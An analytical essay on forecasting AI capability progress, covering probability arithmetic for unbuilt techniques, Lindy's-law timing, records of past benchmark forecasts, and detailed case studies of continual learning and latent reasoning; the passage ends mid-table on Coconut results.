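Suppose ten unbuilt techniques could each give AI systems the same ability, and each has a 10% chance of working in time. Anyone who bets on a particular one will probably lose. But if the ten succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

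1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

Independence is a strong assumption, because all ten may be waiting for the same thing, such as a stronger base model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it arrives in time. If it does, each technique has a 20% chance of working, and if it doesn't, none of them can work. Each technique still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is lower:

0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10) = 45%

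| Number of techniques, each with a 10% chance | At least one works, if independent | At least one works, if all share a prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

If all the ideas depend on a prerequisite that has a 50% chance of being met, adding more ideas can't raise the total above 50%. A forecaster who finds the same obstacle behind several delays should therefore spend more time studying the obstacle than listing ideas.

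The result also depends heavily on each idea's assumed chance of success, and 10% is high for ideas nobody has tested. The re-tests suggested about 4% for an untested proposal, with a range from 1% to 19%. Ten independent ideas at 4% each give a 34% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% if each has a 1% chance and 88% if each has a 19% chance. The estimate for an idea should be lower still if years have passed without a reported result and laboratories could have made serious attempts in that time.

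This arithmetic applies only when any one of the techniques would be enough. If an ability needs two separate advances, and each advance has its own ten independent ideas that each have a 10% chance of working, the chance of getting both advances is 42%, compared with 65% for one.

### How soon the next large advance might come

In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed a way to estimate timing. He argued that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if it needs a new paradigm, meaning an advance as large as the language model. He was answering people who conclude that AGI must be far away because they believe it needs one.

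He relied on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. He dated language models and the Transformer to 2017, so the field had gone nine years without another advance of that size and could expect to wait nine more. The chance that the next one comes within s years is:

s ÷ (t + s)

If the last advance came t years ago, the chance that the next one comes within s years is s/(t + s). With t = 9 and s = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%. This formula holds if today is equally likely to be at any point in the gap between the two advances. If the next advance comes within three years, the gap lasts at most 12 years, so today is in its last quarter. Under that assumption, the chance of being in the last quarter is 25%.

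The assumption that matters most is the choice of the last comparable advance. Alexander's own list of landmarks allows several.

| Last comparable advance | Years since, in 2026 | Chance of the next within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% |
| Transformer and language models (2017) | 9 | 25% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 43% |
| Chain of thought and longer thinking (2024) | 2 | 60% |

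So to use the formula, we must first decide how large an advance AGI needs, which is most of what the sceptics and their opponents disagree about. The formula also gives the chance of any advance of that size, which may not be the one AGI is missing. If only half of such advances would supply what AGI is missing, the 25% chance falls to about 12%.

The list also contains a 43-year gap between networks with several layers in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. A forecaster using the formula in 1976 would have given the next advance a 25% chance of arriving within three years, but it took another 34. The formula also gave a 21% chance of waiting at least that long, so the gap doesn't refute it, but it shows how far a wait can be from the average.

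The choice of rule matters less for the next few years. If large advances instead arrived at a steady average rate of one every nine years, the chance of one within three years would be 28%. Over 20 years the two rules differ more, giving 89% for the steady rate and 69% for Lindy's law.

Alexander's argument is weakest on the time between finding a technique and making it work. He noted that five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but argued that developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. Reasoning training took 30 months from proposal to o1, partly because the base models of 2022 were too weak. If the next large advance also took 30 months, somebody would have to propose it within six months for it to work within three years, and the formula puts the chance of that at 0.5/9.5, or 5%. If it took one year, the chance would be 18%.

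Somebody may already have proposed the next advance. Alexander's list dates the Transformer to its publication but chain of thought to 2024, when o1 came out, although chain-of-thought prompting and STaR both appeared in 2022. A forecaster can date every advance by its proposal and add a delay, or date every advance by its first large-scale success with no added delay. Mixing the two methods makes the forecast hard to interpret.

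Alexander expected the next advance to come sooner than the formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI will soon help them. He also wrote that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better, which would delay the advance. If few laboratories have made a serious attempt since 2017, those nine years are weak evidence of how long a serious search would take.

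In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, reached a roughly similar number by a different method. He started from the human brain, which proves that a good enough learning algorithm exists. Evolution found it using at most 10^45 arithmetic operations, a limit set by thermodynamics. AI developers had used up to about 10^30 in total, and Erdil expected that to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 powers of ten between those limits, the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning. He thought the chance of human-level AI was higher than that, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

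The agreement between Alexander and Erdil is only mildly reassuring, because both calculations spread probability evenly over something unknown and neither uses evidence about an actual technique.

### From a first result to a powerful system

Even if we can predict when a technique will first succeed, we may not know how quickly its results will improve afterwards. One AI safety researcher holds an extreme position on this question, and the replies are useful even to people who find that position implausible.

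This researcher expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all thinking, to come from an undiscovered method closer to the brain's learning algorithm, and never from language models. The researcher concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but cites exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Once the new method does anything impressive, the researcher expects reaching superintelligence to take no more than about 30 person-years of work and two calendar years. Training might eventually need only a single gaming graphics card.

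The reason given for this speed is that language models become useful early by imitating human text, while a method that learns from scratch has to build its understanding on its own. By the time it can do something language models can't, most of its parts must already work. The main analogy is AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program. Getting it to the level of a skilled player was hard, but getting it well beyond that level took little extra work.

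The most detailed reply accepted that a new method might appear but expected a weak, expensive version first. The critic expected somebody to run that version on a huge cluster, possibly combined with language models, and automate a large part of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A method with a simple core can still take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the main ideas of modern language models, yet building them took many years. The critic also estimated that even in Go, going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing.

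Another participant argued that because evolution works by small steps, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations, perhaps 20, that were each useful when they appeared. By that reasoning, researchers who found a few of them would have a partly working system. A third participant objected that people who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may get no motion until they add the last piece.

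Early versions of reasoning training gave only modest gains, which fits the critic's account better. But OpenAI built it on top of language models, so it is a poor test of a method that starts from scratch. Neither side had an example of such a method reaching general abilities.

The critic also estimated about a 3% chance that a very small team would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks. The estimate was about 10% that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there would be a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. These are one person's judgements, but a forecaster can use the second figure directly as the chance that progress suddenly runs ahead of its trend.

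### What a trend already contains

Most capability forecasts start by extending a trend, so a forecaster who then adds gains from unbuilt techniques may count the same progress twice. Suppose a test score has risen by 12 points a year for six years, with 7 points coming from larger training runs and 5 from new techniques. Some techniques succeeded in that time, some failed and others were stuck for the reasons covered earlier. The 5 points a year already reflect those failures and delays.

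A forecaster who extends the 12-point line and then adds 5 points for a promising new technique counts new techniques twice. Subtracting points because a technique is late is the same mistake, since the line already includes the usual delays.

A technique's delay should push back the forecast date only if the trend can't continue without that technique. In the example, two more years on trend would add 24 points, but larger training runs would add only 14 if no new techniques arrived. If one technique is late but others supply the usual 5 points a year, the forecast shouldn't change. If an unusually powerful technique adds 15 points in a year, the forecaster should add only the 10 points above the usual 5.

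Alexander makes a version of this argument. He thinks new paradigms have mattered because they let scaling continue after an older method stopped improving with scale. If language models stopped improving, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while laboratories tried the proposals they already have, and then progress would resume from the same place at about the same rate.

That is probably too smooth. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct to just two innovations, so a trend fitted to a few years may contain one large advance or none. Progress can also speed up. AI benchmarks have seen faster progress since reasoning models arrived in 2024, and a line fitted to earlier years would have been too low. A trend is safer when it covers several large advances. A forecaster should also check whether AI is now shortening the delays, since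 TasteVal's measurements of research skill made one model's median date for superintelligence more than a year earlier.

Extrapolation also requires a trend. Erdil argued that it works only for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He pointed to a 2016 table of what AI could do, from an article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions. When AI can't do a task at all, its score stays at zero and there is no rate of progress to extrapolate, so the forecaster has to ask what training data, computing and scoring the task would need.

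#### The case for a longer wait

Seven weeks later, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) used a trend to argue for caution. Erdil estimated that AI was about 20 years from automating all work that people can do remotely, with a 30% chance of doing so within ten. He valued that work at roughly $20 trillion a year in wages and asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach the same level. Simply extrapolating Nvidia's revenue gave seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

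He also argued that researchers need a lot of computing to discover important innovations, and that many innovations work only at large scale. Having many more AI researchers would therefore help less than it seems if computing didn't grow too. He gave a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing no more than doubled.

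The slowdown hasn't shown up yet in the companies' sales. Erdil put the AI industry's revenue in early 2025 in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. These figures measure something different from Nvidia's revenue, and a slowdown could still come. But his dates are late mainly because he was forecasting an economic result. An AI system may be able to do a job years before companies have enough chips, or enough confidence, to use it everywhere, so forecasts of ability and of wages need separate dates.

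### How such forecasts have turned out

The mathematics benchmark MATH is the best documented case because researchers published a trend, paid people to forecast the score and later recorded what raised it. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The researchers' best model solved 6.9%. On a small sample, a computer science PhD student who didn't much like mathematics solved 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that the researchers estimated a model would need 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, and they concluded that progress would require new algorithms.

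In August 2021 a research group led by Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's creators, had professional forecasters predict what the best score would be on future dates. They expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high.

On 30 June 2022 Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, roughly the score forecast for 2025. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained PaLM, an existing Google language model, further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, and for its best results it wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer.

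| Parameters | PaLM | After training on maths text | With the most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the extra training added about 25 points and voting about 17. Increasing size alone helped little, as Hendrycks and colleagues had found. The 62-billion-parameter version passed 40% with about 10^24 times fewer parameters than they had extrapolated would be needed. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, which Steinhardt wrote soon afterwards, noted that the largest version scored only 7 points higher than the 62-billion-parameter one.

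All of Minerva's ingredients existed before it came out. Training on specialised text had already helped with programming in 2021, and other researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting earlier in 2022. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt put chain-of-thought prompting first among the changes that had made Minerva work. Yet someone forecasting from named techniques in 2021 would probably have dismissed chain-of-thought prompting, because Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models were less accurate when they wrote out their steps before answering.

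Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that larger models wouldn't be enough and that the field needed better methods, but it didn't follow that 40% was far away. Their 10^35 estimate assumed that nobody would change the method, as did the estimate that Cobbe and colleagues made for grade-school problems the same year. The professional forecasters were predicting what would actually happen, so they should have given more weight to the possibility that some new method would work, even without guessing which one. A score of 6.9% on a new test that few people had worked on was weak evidence about what was possible.

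Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023 and scored it in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. His reasons were less accurate than the forecast itself. He hadn't considered the effect of training on more general data, or that the next record-holder might use less specialised maths text than Minerva. Lightman and colleagues did use one technique he had listed, a better way of choosing among answers than majority vote, and it added about 10 points. Their result didn't count, because the training had used data that the rules excluded. A forecast that named this technique would have failed because of that exclusion, but the capability forecast was about right because other gains made up the difference.

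#### Too slow on capabilities

Later capability forecasts have been mixed over short periods and poor over longer ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

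In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had been more optimistic about progress than most forecasters, and had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

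Forecasts about research mathematics were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was also too fast, since events moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

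He traced his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

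Todd chose which forecasts to review and graded his own, and 18 months of unusually fast progress is a small sample. Still, his results agree with the MATH case. In both, forecasters would have done better by giving a wider range and assuming a steeper trend, even without knowing which technique would succeed.

#### Too early on techniques

Forecasts that name a technique have often set the deadline too early. OpenAI released Universe in 2016, years before the language models it needed existed.

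Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in the same year that within five years computers would read medical scans better than any person and radiology would no longer be a profession. In a June 2026 interview, quoted in the Townhall opinion piece *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he called this "way early". Regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, so he had the direction right. But he had modelled the whole profession on a former student who only read scans, and he hadn't expected that cheaper readings would lead hospitals to order more scans. His forecast combined a technique, a date and an effect on jobs, and he was right only about the technique.

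The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its staff describe the misses as "Timing, more than direction", and several came true after the deadline. Others had the right trend but the wrong company. Most of these predictions weren't about techniques, but forecasters should expect this pattern when a prediction adds details that the outcome doesn't require.

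These examples don't prove that forecasters always underestimate progress in capabilities or always expect techniques too early. In Steinhardt's 2021 contest, progress was slower than forecasters expected on one of the four benchmarks, which measured how well image-recognition models handle images altered to fool them.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know whether an AI agent will complete at least half of a fixed set of month-long engineering projects without human help by the end of 2028. The best agent now completes 10%. The figures in this example are invented, except those from the re-tests and Lindy's law.

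*Extending the trend.* The forecaster works in odds to avoid Todd's mistake with low scores. A 10% success rate means odds of 1 to 9, and 50% means even odds, so the odds must rise ninefold, or about 3.2 doublings. They have recently doubled every seven months, which would bring the agent to 50% in about 22 months, around October 2028. Over a longer period they doubled only once a year, which would mean early 2030. The forecaster gives most of the weight to the recent trend because nothing suggests it is ending, and estimates a 60% chance of meeting the deadline if current methods keep the trend going.

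To judge whether the trend needs a new technique, the forecaster looks for signs that current methods are reaching their limits, such as scores that stop rising as developers spend more on training. The forecaster finds few such signs, and the agent already completes some of the projects, so it has at least some of the ability it needs. The forecaster gives a 60% chance that current methods are enough to reach the threshold.

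*Estimate the replacements.* If current methods stall, ten untested proposals might take over. Each has a 4% chance of ever working, from the re-tests, and the forecaster guesses that half of those that work would do so within two years. That leaves 2% each:

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

If all ten share a prerequisite that has a 50% chance of arriving, the result is 17%, because correlation matters little when each chance is this small. Lindy's law, counting from 2017, also gives 18% for two years. The agreement is a coincidence, but a large gap between the two estimates would have been a warning.

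The forecast combines the chances of meeting the deadline on each path. If current methods stall and a replacement is found, the chance is only 40%, because the replacement would arrive late. If nothing replaces them, slower progress still has a 5% chance of being enough.

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.18 × 0.4 + 0.82 × 0.05) = 41%

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough to reach the threshold | 40% | 60% | 80% |
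| If so, an agent reaches it by the end of 2028 | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| If not, a new technique works at scale in time | 5% | 18% | 35% |
| If one does, an agent reaches the threshold by the end of 2028 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| If none does, an agent still reaches it by then | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| **Chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2028** | **19%** | **41%** | **66%** |

The outer columns set every step to its worst or best value at once, which is unlikely, so the range is wider than it needs to be. Changing one step at a time is more informative. Raising only the first row from 40% to 80% raises the answer from 31% to 50%. Raising only the chance of a new technique from 5% to 35% raises it from 39% to 43%.

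A sudden jump ahead of the trend could raise the total a little. The critic gave such a jump a 10% chance. Even if that whole chance fell within these two years and a jump always led to success, it would add about six points.

The forecaster then repeats the calculation for the end of 2030. If current methods are enough, the trend would almost certainly have reached the threshold by then, so the forecaster raises that step to 95%. The replacements have had more time, so the chance that at least one works is now 28%, and if one does, the chance of reaching the threshold is 70%. If none works, slow progress still has a 15% chance of reaching it. The total probability of reaching the threshold by the end of 2030 is 69%. A straight line between the two dates puts the median at about August 2029.

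In a named-technique forecast from the same figures, the forecaster's favourite among the ten proposals has a 2% chance of working by the end of 2028, though the re-tests are consistent with anything from 0.5% to almost 10%. That twentyfold uncertainty hardly affects the capability forecast as long as current methods keep improving. If they stalled in 2027, the forecaster would have to set the first row to zero. The chance for 2028 would then drop to 11%, or anywhere from 7% to 17% depending on the estimate for new techniques.

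## Two unfinished cases: continual learning and latent reasoning

People often name continual learning, or lasting improvement on the job, as the obvious next step after reasoning models. Others name latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal numbers instead of written words. Neither had a clear large-scale success by December 2026, and they seem to be delayed for different reasons. Continual learning in a model's weights has roughly a 30% chance of a clear success by the end of 2028, and latent reasoning has about a 10% chance. Systems that get better at a job by keeping notes have around an 80% chance.

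### Why new training damages old skills

A network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, so a change that helps with one task can spoil another. A network with two weights is enough to show this:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Suppose the old task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. With both weights at 1, the network gets this right. The new task is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the new task raises w₁ to 3 but doesn't change w₂, because the second input is 0. The network now solves the new task but outputs 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both, but the new training doesn't move w₂ towards −1.

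Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer. The usual remedy is to mix old training data with the new, which in the example would lead to the weights that solve both tasks. But retraining a model on much of its old data after every day of use would be slow and expensive.

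IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes two other remedies. One adds capacity for each new skill. The other protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and its best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017. It trains the network to reduce this total:

error on the new task + strength × Σ importance × (new weight − old weight)²

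Protecting a weight can keep the network from fully learning the new task. If the penalty on w₁ is as strong as the new training, w₁ stops at 2, and the network is wrong by 1 on both tasks.

Experts disagree about how badly this affects large models. Gwern Branwen writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that it doesn't happen to large pretrained models because they have so much spare capacity. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, has had a different experience. He said in a September 2026 discussion that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, according to Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?", where RSI means AI that improves itself). Reinforcement learning does less damage because it barely changes the weights, but for the same reason it adds little knowledge. Branwen and O'Neill could both be right if each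 update does a little harm and the harm accumulates. In that case O'Neill's experience matters more, because a model that learns on the job would need hundreds of updates.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually, so he has a stake in being right.

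### How long has continual learning been delayed?

The proposal date for continual learning depends on what counts as the technique. Elastic weight consolidation dates from 2017, but nobody then had a general-purpose model to deploy. For language models, a better date is December 2024, when Google researchers published Titans, a design that updates some of its own weights as it processes text. The paper contains both a clear proposal and a small-scale result.

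The closest thing to a large-scale success is a model that suggests edits in Cursor's programming tools, which the company keeps updating using more than 400 million requests a day. Dwarkesh Patel gives this example in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). The success is narrow because every request gives the model the same kind of feedback, whether the user accepted the edit. Patel had not yet seen a model learn different things for different users. The delay is therefore nine years by the first date and two by the second, and the second is a better indication of whether the idea can work.

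### Does progress depend on it?

Patel thinks that models will remain much less useful than people until they can learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answered that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each small part of their job, or a new one for each laboratory that prepares its slides differently.

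By June he had added an argument about practice. Agents had improved much more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though a program can check whether an agent ordered the right item online, just as it can check code. He suggested that one reason is that a thousand copies of an agent can try to repair identical copies of the same software, but an online shop will block a thousand bots that try the same checkout. Letting agents practice on copies of popular websites may solve that problem. But nobody can copy an election or a court case, so a model would have to learn such work from a few real attempts.

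This is a plausible account of why AI is uneven, but Patel doesn't measure how much the missing technique slows progress. He also notes other reasons for slow progress with computers, such as a shortage of good visual training data. A commenter on his December essay proposed working around the problem by having tens of thousands of copies collect experience, then training the next model on all of it. Each copy would still learn inefficiently, but together they might master a new job faster than a person. The commenter conceded that this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because the copies couldn't fight a thousand wars for practice.

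In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, was asked why the world might not have superintelligence by 2036. Millidge answered that AI might generalise poorly and researchers might also fail to solve continual learning, but thought this outcome unlikely.

### The predictions for 2026

Transformer collected several predictions about continual learning. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy thought the field needed three to five more big papers.

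In December 2025, Patel was more cautious. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. In his June 2026 essay, he imagines a faster path. By the end of 2027, a model might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and store what it had learned in its weights. He says this could happen but gives no probability.

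In early December 2026, Douglas's forecast had less than a month left to come true, and he had not defined "satisfying". Tests published this year make it hard to call the problem solved, but they also show that systems have begun to learn from experience without changing their weights. That would satisfy some people who made or heard the prediction.

### Will notes do instead?

A model can keep its weights fixed and write down what it learns. Developers already give agents files of notes, searchable documents and summaries of earlier work. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, finds that research has shifted from the model itself to the memory, tools and rules around it.

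A model can keep weeks of notes in its context window. Suppose it can read a million tokens at once and needs half of that space for its current task. If it adds 10,000 tokens of essential notes a day and stores longer documents elsewhere, the other half lasts 50 days. By then its developer may have released a better model, which can shorten the notes and continue from them. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects larger systems to become indistinguishable from human learners without any special solution.

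Patel calculates that Meta's Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token it is reading, so a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of training text, about 35 million times less. Newer designs use less working memory, but a model still can't simply keep a full record of years at work in it.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much systems gain from experience. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately confusing names. It may make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and earns more by using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system with its earlier experience and again without it, then calculated:

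gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

A strong model that learns nothing scores zero. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, scored 25.4%, and the same model with a notepad scored 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate method that maintains a playbook of lessons, scored 8.6% and cost more than any other system. Agents often held on to early mistakes even when told their answers were wrong. These models date from the first half of 2026, so the scores are already somewhat old.

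Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* provides more recent evidence. An agent plays an obscure board game ten times, taking notes, and is scored out of 21 objectives on the better of its last two games. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing this score with the same model's score when it plays only two games. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

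Going from no gain to as many as five objectives in about three months is strong evidence that taking notes helps, though it comes from one game. Epoch AI stopped running 18-game trials because the additional games were expensive and had so far had little effect. An outside audit in July had found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with irrelevant stories. If better models fix those problems, they may also learn more from long experience.

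*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared changing a model's weights with giving it notes and prompts. It tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model, in several kinds of changing environment. One method, self-distillation, trains the model on new material while pulling it towards its previous version.

| What changed | Best result | What went wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
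| Three unrelated subjects, one after another | Self-distillation finished level with or above the original model on all three | A prompt that rewrote itself gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Facts on Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning gained 1.6 points on average and kept its old facts | Self-distillation cut the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
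| Clues to share prices in company reports | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years | Reinforcement learning got worse, because luck affected the rewards |

No method worked everywhere, and prompts alone were usually not enough. But on chains of three tasks in an email program, a playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success from 32.4% to 46.5%. On chains of ten tasks, success fell close to zero with or without training. Results from one small model can't establish what the largest models need, especially since note-taking improves so much with model strength.

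### Do working methods only need scaling?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, argues that weight-based continual learning may be closer than people assume. Its main evidence is Titans and its successor, Hope. Titans adds a small memory network to a language model. The memory network takes a small training step to store surprising text, while the main model stays fixed. Hope extends these updates to most of the network, with some parts changing quickly and others slowly.

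In one experiment, researchers gave models material on two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model that kept everything in its working memory got much worse at Manchu once it also had the Kalamang material. A version that learned at three speeds almost returned to the level it had reached on one language alone.

These models were small, with at most 760 million parameters for Titans and 1.3 billion for Hope, though the researchers also fitted part of Hope's design to an existing model with 8 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the work probably just makes a model forget a little less. The researchers did not test whether Hope could learn a new skill in a real job. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, also doubted that Hope would be enough.

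The comparison on Qwen3-8B included another method that changes weights while the model reads, and it hardly improved anything. This is only weak evidence against Titans and Hope, because the researchers reset those changes after each input, so the model could not build up experience.

Patel suspects that the obstacle is the training signal, and he favours *on-policy self-distillation*. For example, after a week in an office, a model may have read that invoices above €5,000 need two signatures. The developer gives the same model a new invoice without that history and lets it write an answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities at each token towards those it would have produced with the history, so the lesson stays in the weights after the history is gone. This method provides feedback on every token and doesn't need a program to check the answer. But the model must already have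 understood the lesson while reading, and O'Neill's report of forgetting covers this method too.

The claim that methods already exist is largely right for narrow jobs. Baseten (2026), which sells model training, calls continual learning for specialised tasks "essentially solved", because a company can keep collecting examples and retraining. O'Neill said Cursor tests a new version of its programming model every five hours and releases it if the scores improve.

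Training separate weights for each user makes a model more expensive to run. A chip can answer many users at once when they share one set of weights, but it has to load and process different sets separately. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at ordinary precision, so full copies for a million users would take 16 million gigabytes. Small add-on weights, such as LoRA, need much less memory but can store less information. The first customers for individualized weights will therefore probably be large companies.

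### A forecast for continual learning

The most likely cause of the delay is that a prerequisite is missing: a way to learn a lot from one customer's few examples without damaging the model's other abilities. Serving costs also contribute, and each improvement in note-taking reduces the incentive to develop the harder method.

A clear test of learning by any means is whether an AI system achieves a gain of at least 50% on new tasks like those in *Continual Learning Bench* by the end of 2028. A reasonable estimate of the chance is 80%, with a range from 65% to 90%. The best gain in the study was 25.4%, and learning through notes has improved quickly since.

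To show that a model has learned in its weights, the test has to remove its notes and history after a month of work for one customer. The model should then make at least a quarter fewer mistakes on new tasks from that job than it did on the first day, and lose no more than one point on a broad set of other tests. A leading developer has to offer such a model to customers by the end of 2028.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
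|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer makes a serious attempt | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| If so, some method passes the test | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| If so, the developer releases it in time | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| **Chance of success by the end of 2028** | **12%** | **32%** | **57%** |

These inputs are judgements. Any particular method has a much lower chance of working. Re-tests suggest the chance is about 11% for a technique with a published success. If half of the techniques that work do so within two years, Hope's chance of working in that time is around 5%.

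### How latent reasoning works

Before a language model picks each token, it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. In latent reasoning, the model uses that list as its next input instead of picking a token.

The list can hold far more information than a word. Choosing one token from 100,000 gives at most 16.6 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many. These figures are upper limits, and most of the list's capacity may be useless. In ordinary models, each layer can also use results that lower layers computed in earlier steps, but a result from the last layer can reach the first layer of the next step only through the chosen word.

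In December 2024, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, tested the idea with a method called Coconut, described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They first trained GPT-2 on written solutions. Then they replaced the first written step with latent steps and trained the model again, repeating this with each following step until no written steps remained.

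| Test | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 42.9%, using 25 tokens | 34.1%, using 8 |
| ProntoQA, simple logic | 98.8%, using 93 tokens | 99.8%, using 9 |
| ProsQA, logic that needs planning | 77.5%, using 49 tokens | 97.0%, using 14 |

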